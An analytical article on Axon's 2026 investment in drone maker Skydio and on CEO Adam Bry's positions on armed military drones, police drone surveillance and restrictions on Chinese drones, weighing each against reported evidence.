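On 5 November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, more than ten times what the company had raised in April. The valuation had also gone up, as it had at each earlier round with a published figure:

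| Date | Investment | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3 million | not published |
| March 2021 | $170 million | more than $1 billion |
| February 2023 | $230 million | $2.2 billion |
| November 2024 | $170 million | not published |
| April 2026 | $110 million | $4.4 billion, including the new money |
| November 2026 | $1.2 billion | $5.2 billion, before the new money |

Axon and Skydio considered a full acquisition but rejected it, according to Page (2026) in *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*. Instead, Axon is taking a minority stake without voting rights. Skydio remains independent and keeps control of its defence business, while Axon becomes the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety customers in the United States and Canada.

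Axon therefore gains no say in shareholder votes, but it gains considerable influence over public safety, one of Skydio's main markets. Police forces in that market will have to buy Skydio drones through Axon, and Skydio will depend on Axon's sales staff to reach them. Hupp (2026), in *Axon (NASDAQ: AXON) lines up $1.2 billion Skydio stake and distribution rights*, reported the companies' figures of more than 1,500 public safety customers and more than 28 million Americans living within two miles of a Skydio dock. Skydio expected about $1 billion in bookings, or signed orders, in its current financial year. Bookings can take years to become revenue, so the figure does not mean that Skydio had $1 billion in annual sales.

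Defence is probably still at least as important. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, says defence contracts make up more than half of Skydio's bookings. However, its profile also lists just over 200 public safety customers, Skydio's own figure from early 2023, so the defence share may be out of date too.

Skydio will receive only part of the $1.2 billion. SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) that Axon is buying both new shares from Skydio and old ones from existing shareholders, using cash and its own stock. Hupp described one agreement for 25 million new shares at $10.19617 each, or about $255 million, half of it in cash. If those are the only new shares, most of the $1.2 billion will go to existing shareholders, leaving much less for factories.

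Axon said the deal would add "approximately 20%" to its ownership. This must mean 20 percentage points, because $1.2 billion buys about a fifth of a company worth $5.2 billion or a little more. If all the shares were new, the company would be worth $6.4 billion after the deal and Axon would have bought 18.75% of it. If only $255 million went on new shares and Axon paid the same price for existing ones, it would have bought 22%. Both figures are close to 20%, so the percentage isn't enough to work out how the money is split between new and existing shares.

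Some reports put Axon's total stake at about 37%, which would mean it already owned about 17%. That is possible, since Axon had been a shareholder since 2023. But Axon's announced terms, as Hupp and SecurityInfoWatch reported them, give only the increase, so the 37% figure should be treated as an estimate. The companies expected the transactions to close in late 2026 and early 2027, so at least part of the deal was still pending at the beginning of December 2026.

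## Bry's views on weapons, policing and Chinese drones, and the evidence on each

Skydio earns much of its money from armed forces and police, and it gains when the government keeps Chinese drones off the American market. When Bry defends arming drones, flying them over cities or restricting DJI, he is therefore also defending his own business, though some of his arguments are good.

### Weapons

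In July 2020, when Skydio announced the X2 for military and corporate customers, it published principles for responsible use. It promised, "We will not put weapons on our drones", and also promised not to sell to repressive regimes. It said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In an accompanying essay, *Skydio Mission and Responsible Use Principles*, Bry wrote that companies must confront the misuse of their products but should not be "the final arbiter of appropriate conduct", because the governments of free societies have a critical role.

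Read literally, the weapons promise covered only what Skydio itself would attach to a drone, not what a customer might attach later. Bry's comments at the time suggested a broader commitment. Hollister reports in *Skydio says it’s not pivoting away from consumer drones* that Bry said Skydio would also not work with a company that planned to arm its drones, and that shipping a product and washing your hands of it was "not our approach". Skydio already had contracts with the US Army and Air Force when it made the promise, so it knew that soldiers would be using its drones.

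Bry took a different position in June 2026 on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in an episode transcribed as *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*. The host, Nilay Patel, asked whether Skydio had red lines, meaning military uses of its technology that it would refuse to allow. "This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong," Bry replied. He said Skydio's earlier statements had led people inside and outside the company to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones.

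The Army had run trials in which soldiers dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). Some people at Skydio wanted to shut the trials down, but Bry did not think it was the company's place to decide.

Bry called it "dangerously misguided" to write policies forbidding certain uses of Skydio's drones, and gave two reasons. He argued that soldiers risk their lives and answer to elected leaders, so they are in a better position to choose their tools than engineers in a Silicon Valley office. He also argued that such policies lead to what he called adverse selection. If Skydio's terms of service forbid a use, the US military's lawyers will read them and the military will probably comply, perhaps by not buying the drone at all. Terrorists and hostile states will ignore the terms and buy the drone anyway or hack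 it, so the terms restrain only the people Skydio trusts most.

This is a good argument against relying on terms of service, but a much weaker one for building a weapon. Patel distinguished the two, noting that Skydio could decline a military order for a drone with a grenade dropper. Bry responded by returning to terms of service. But an enemy who ignores those terms can misuse only what Skydio has made. If the company never builds software for aiming at people, nobody can get it from Skydio, while building it would add to what an enemy could steal or copy.

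To justify building a weapon, Bry has to rely on the democratic argument and on his view that American troops should have the best equipment in a technology race with China. Many people will find that persuasive, but a company can decline an order without overruling an elected government, which can buy from someone else or adapt the drones it already owns. A refusal harms soldiers only if no other supplier is as good, which might be true of Skydio's navigation software but is unlikely for a device that drops grenades.

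Bry's objection to red lines in general also goes too far. Skydio's promise not to sell to repressive regimes is itself a red line. Because it governs whom Skydio sells to, it restricts even buyers who would ignore terms of service, unless they buy through a reseller.

Other robot makers have kept the kind of rule that Bry now rejects. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* describes terms of sale that forbid customers from using its robots as weapons, and a pledge by six companies not to arm theirs. The company was concerned about public trust in robots that move around where people live and work. Skydio needs the same trust because its drones fly over cities, and a rule can support that trust even if a terrorist would ignore it.

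DroneXL judged Bry's position "intellectually defensible and self-serving at the same time", which seems right. His interest in military sales doesn't make his argument false, but it is a reason to give little weight to his claim, made without examples, that red lines usually end up on the wrong side of moral questions. DroneXL also said that the grenade trials did exactly what Skydio had promised not to do. That is a little unfair if the promise is read literally, since soldiers carried out the trials, but it is a reasonable reading of what Bry had led people to expect.

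The democratic argument has a further problem when the customer is a police force, because if elected officials have made no rule, a company that leaves the decision to them has left it to the police. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that whether American police arm drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on law. EFF took Bry's remarks as a sign that Skydio would not restrict its customers at all. This goes further than what he said, since he was talking about the military, but he did not rule out armed police drones in the interview either. EFF wants lawmakers to pass a ban, which is consistent with Bry's view that elected governments should decide.

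Bry did not expressly withdraw the 2020 principle opposing fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Army's trials did not test the principle, because a person controlled the release. But his argument against red lines would also apply to this one, yet the principles were still on Skydio's website in June 2026, so it is unclear how firmly the company holds to them.

### Policing

Bry told The Verge that a police drone is "like a flying body camera". It goes to a known emergency and records what happens there, so it should collect much less about everyone else than cameras that run all the time. He contrasted it with the number-plate readers of Flock Safety, whose value lies in a database of where every car has been.

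He also pointed to two safeguards. City councils have to approve Skydio's police contracts, he said, so residents can turn up and object. Police can also publish their flights on Skydio's Transparency Dashboard, which shows where each drone went, what it was responding to and what ground its camera covered. Skydio added the camera coverage after a woman feared that a police drone had been looking at her on her own property. Bry accepted that privacy concerns are legitimate, but asked people to weigh them against what they would want if someone were breaking into their house or a relative were lost in the woods.

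The body-camera comparison fits a single flight better than the system Bry hopes to see. He wants a drone to go to every 911 call by default. He has put the number of calls at about 300 million a year, which would mean more than 800,000 flights a day. Each flight might be narrow in scope, but together they would film a great deal of ordinary life.

Police have also used the drones for things other than emergency calls. DroneXL's editor, Haye Kesteloo, watched New York police fly Skydio drones at the city's "No Kings" protests. The drones hovered over the crowds, landing only for new batteries before returning to the same spot. Kesteloo is a critic of Skydio, but his account is first-hand and includes photographs. Police may have good reasons to watch a large crowd, but doing so for hours is hard to reconcile with Bry's description, or with his 2020 statement to Hollister that drones should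 be for emergencies, "not active surveillance", a distinction he called "a pretty clear line". IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* reported similar flights by Skydio drones in Los Angeles.

Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), replied to Bry directly in October 2026. The Dispute Index's *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (2026) quotes him calling the claim that police use is narrow "just not accurate." He cited patrols and flights over protests and rallies. Skydio's own account of Oklahoma City's programme includes watching over the state fair as well as answering calls. These examples don't establish how common such flights are, but they show that neither the technology nor the contracts limit police to emergencies.

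The most detailed evidence comes from data exposed by accident. In July 2026 WIRED reported that two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, had found live video from five San Francisco police drones on the open internet. They recorded the feeds for about 48 hours in June, capturing 20 flights, with more than three hours of colour video and about as much thermal video. The data also included the drones' locations and the names of six pilots.

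Some flights fitted Bry's description well. In one case, drones followed a man suspected of stealing from a vehicle while officers closed in. Others were harder to defend. A drone sent to look for a prowler zoomed in on a young person sitting on a roof with headphones on, then flew away. Another followed two men in a car until they parked and went to play basketball. WIRED's software counted 34 people in one frame of a downtown crossing.

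Stanley watched the videos and described them in an article for the ACLU. He could see furniture and people through apartment windows. Nobody in the footage seemed to notice the drone, whereas officers usually wear body cameras in plain sight. Many flights appeared to achieve nothing, though Stanley acknowledged that some were for training and that finding nothing can save officers a trip. He wanted independent researchers to work out how often the flights are useful, which would also be the best way to test Bry's claims about their benefits.

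The leak came from ReadyLink, a Skydio feature that lets people watch a drone's video through a web link. These links usually expire after 24 hours and can require a PIN. Someone with access to the police department's account had created one that lasted a year and had no PIN, and it ended up in a public archive of web addresses. The link had been open for about six months when the researchers found it. Skydio took the feed down quickly after they reported it.

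About a week after WIRED's report, Bry responded in *No data breach but plenty we can do better*. He said nobody had hacked Skydio, but that its product had made it "much too easy" to create such a link and had given customers no way to see who was watching. He apologised to the police and the city, and said Skydio was already making the links more secure. His response addressed the security failure well, but did not deal with what the videos showed about the flights.

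The videos also gave outsiders a rare chance to compare police flight records with the actual flights. Stanley found little explanation in the records. One listed a flight as a "Criminal Investigation" with the purpose "Check on Well-Being". Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, later found vague and missing data in San Francisco's flight records.

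Skydio's dashboard doesn't include video, and WIRED reported that most American police departments rarely release any. Chula Vista, the Californian city whose police pioneered drone-as-first-responder programmes, spent years in court trying to keep its footage secret, until an appeals court ruled that it could not automatically withhold all of it. The objective video record that Bry praises is therefore seen mostly by police and city officials. When Patel asked who could independently check the dashboard, Bry pointed to elected sheriffs, mayors and the local news. Sheriffs and city leaders can watch the video, but they are in charge of the agencies that fly the drones. Reporters, who are more independent, can rarely get the footage.

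Council approval has been a weak check in San Francisco too. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argued that drone use there had outgrown the police department's written policy and escaped local and state oversight. *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12*, an objection to a proposed police order, reports that the city's elected Board of Supervisors had approved a list of uses that did not include patrols. The department then disclosed about 1,122 deployments in 2025, some of them for patrols. By the letter's count, the approved policy allowed roughly 350. In June 2026 the board unanimously approved the department's annual report and authorised the department to carry on as the report described. Elected officials had the final say, as Bry promised, but only after the police had expanded the programme.

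Money can also come from outside the city budget. The Los Angeles Police Commission accepted a $2.1 million donation towards the city's Skydio programme through a police charity, according to IBTimes UK. Such a gift removes cost as one of the main reasons for a public argument.

Bry said in June that he had once expected public opposition to be a big barrier, but "we just haven't seen that". In October, *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (Ortiz, 2026) reported an intense backlash over surveillance without warrants. Bry can no longer say that there is no opposition, but he may be right that it has not stopped sales, since cities are still adopting the drones quickly.

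### Chinese drones

Bry has argued against Chinese drones before Congress more than once. In June 2024 he testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing on China's efforts to dominate semiconductors, shipbuilding and drones. He made a more careful argument to The Verge, saying that the danger depends on who is using the drone.

Bry thinks it is plainly a terrible idea for the military to buy drones from China. For cities and infrastructure, he sees a cybersecurity risk, because an internet-connected drone kept in a dock at a nuclear power station might send data to Chinese servers. He did not claim that hobbyists' drones pose this risk, but he was concerned that buying Chinese ones helps pay for China's military supply chain, since consumer and military drones use many of the same parts, as the war in Ukraine has shown.

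The government's action was much less selective. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added DJI to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, which prevents new DJI models from getting the authorisation they need to be sold in the United States. Patel described the decision as a ban on foreign-made drones generally. DJI has asked a federal appeals court to review the decision, and estimates that it will lose about $1.56 billion in American revenue in 2026. DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI had formally requested a security review and that no federal agency had carried one out. Without such a review, the public has little evidence on whether DJI's drones send data to China, although Bry's industrial argument doesn't depend on whether they do.

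Skydio lobbied for restrictions on DJI for years, according to DroneXL, which considers Skydio the main beneficiary of the ban. Bry has acknowledged that the company has a lobbying team, which he says works to secure budgets for customers and shape regulation. He also said that an unnamed competitor, almost certainly DJI, outspends Skydio four to one. The lobbying does not prove that Skydio caused the ban, since officials in both parties had their own reasons to worry about Chinese drones. But it does make it odd that Bry told Patel he did not "really care" whether Chinese drones were allowed in the market "from a product development standpoint". That may be true of the engineering, because Skydio's military customers have to compete with Chinese drones whatever the law says, but it can hardly be true of sales.

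Patel also asked whether Skydio's drones contained Chinese parts. "Very, very, very, very few," Bry said. Skydio's direct suppliers, which provide parts such as camera modules, processors and circuit boards, are now all outside China. But he could not be certain about those companies' own suppliers, and said that anyone who claimed to have no Chinese content was "deluding themselves". DroneXL thought this undermined the security case against DJI, but it does so only in part. A simple component on a circuit board can't send video to Beijing, so its presence does little to weaken the argument about data. Reliance on Chinese parts weakens the argument about supply more, because a shortage of even a harmless component can stop production, as Skydio learned when it lost its Chinese batteries.

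The ban is hardest on agencies that used DJI drones because they were cheap. Patel described volunteer fire departments that search for missing people with donated consumer drones costing about $800 and could never afford a $50,000 Skydio programme. In the ACLU paper *Drones for Them Not Us* (2026), Stanley warned that the ban could turn drones into an expensive speciality for police and the military.

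Bry replied that agencies should look at the cost of each mission instead of the price of the drone. He said drones in docks fly five to ten times as much as hand-flown ones and need less of a trained pilot's time. This reasoning applies less well to a small fire department. An X10 without a dock costs about $15,000, nearly 19 times as much as an $800 drone. If both last equally long and the X10 flies ten times as often, its hardware still costs almost twice as much per flight, and a dock adds substantially to the price. Any saving would have to come from labour, which volunteers provide free. A small department also may not have ten times as many emergencies to fly to. Skydio's indoor drone, the R10, costs only $6,000 but is no use for searching a forest.

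Bry prefers the fixed-wing F10 for rural areas. He said it could cover a radius of about 50 miles from its dock and reach someone 30 miles away in 10 minutes, but that trip would take 18 minutes at the speed he gave, 100 miles per hour. That would still be very useful. Several departments might share one aircraft, though someone would need to fund the purchase.

Bry conceded that China is still better at manufacturing drones and leads in cheap, hand-flown ones, but said Skydio leads in docked, autonomous systems. His security argument is therefore strongest for docked systems, where he says Skydio can already beat DJI, and weakest for the cheap drones that Skydio doesn't make. When Patel asked him to build an inexpensive consumer drone again, Bry said he would love to and hoped another American company would, but "it's unlikely that it'll be us".
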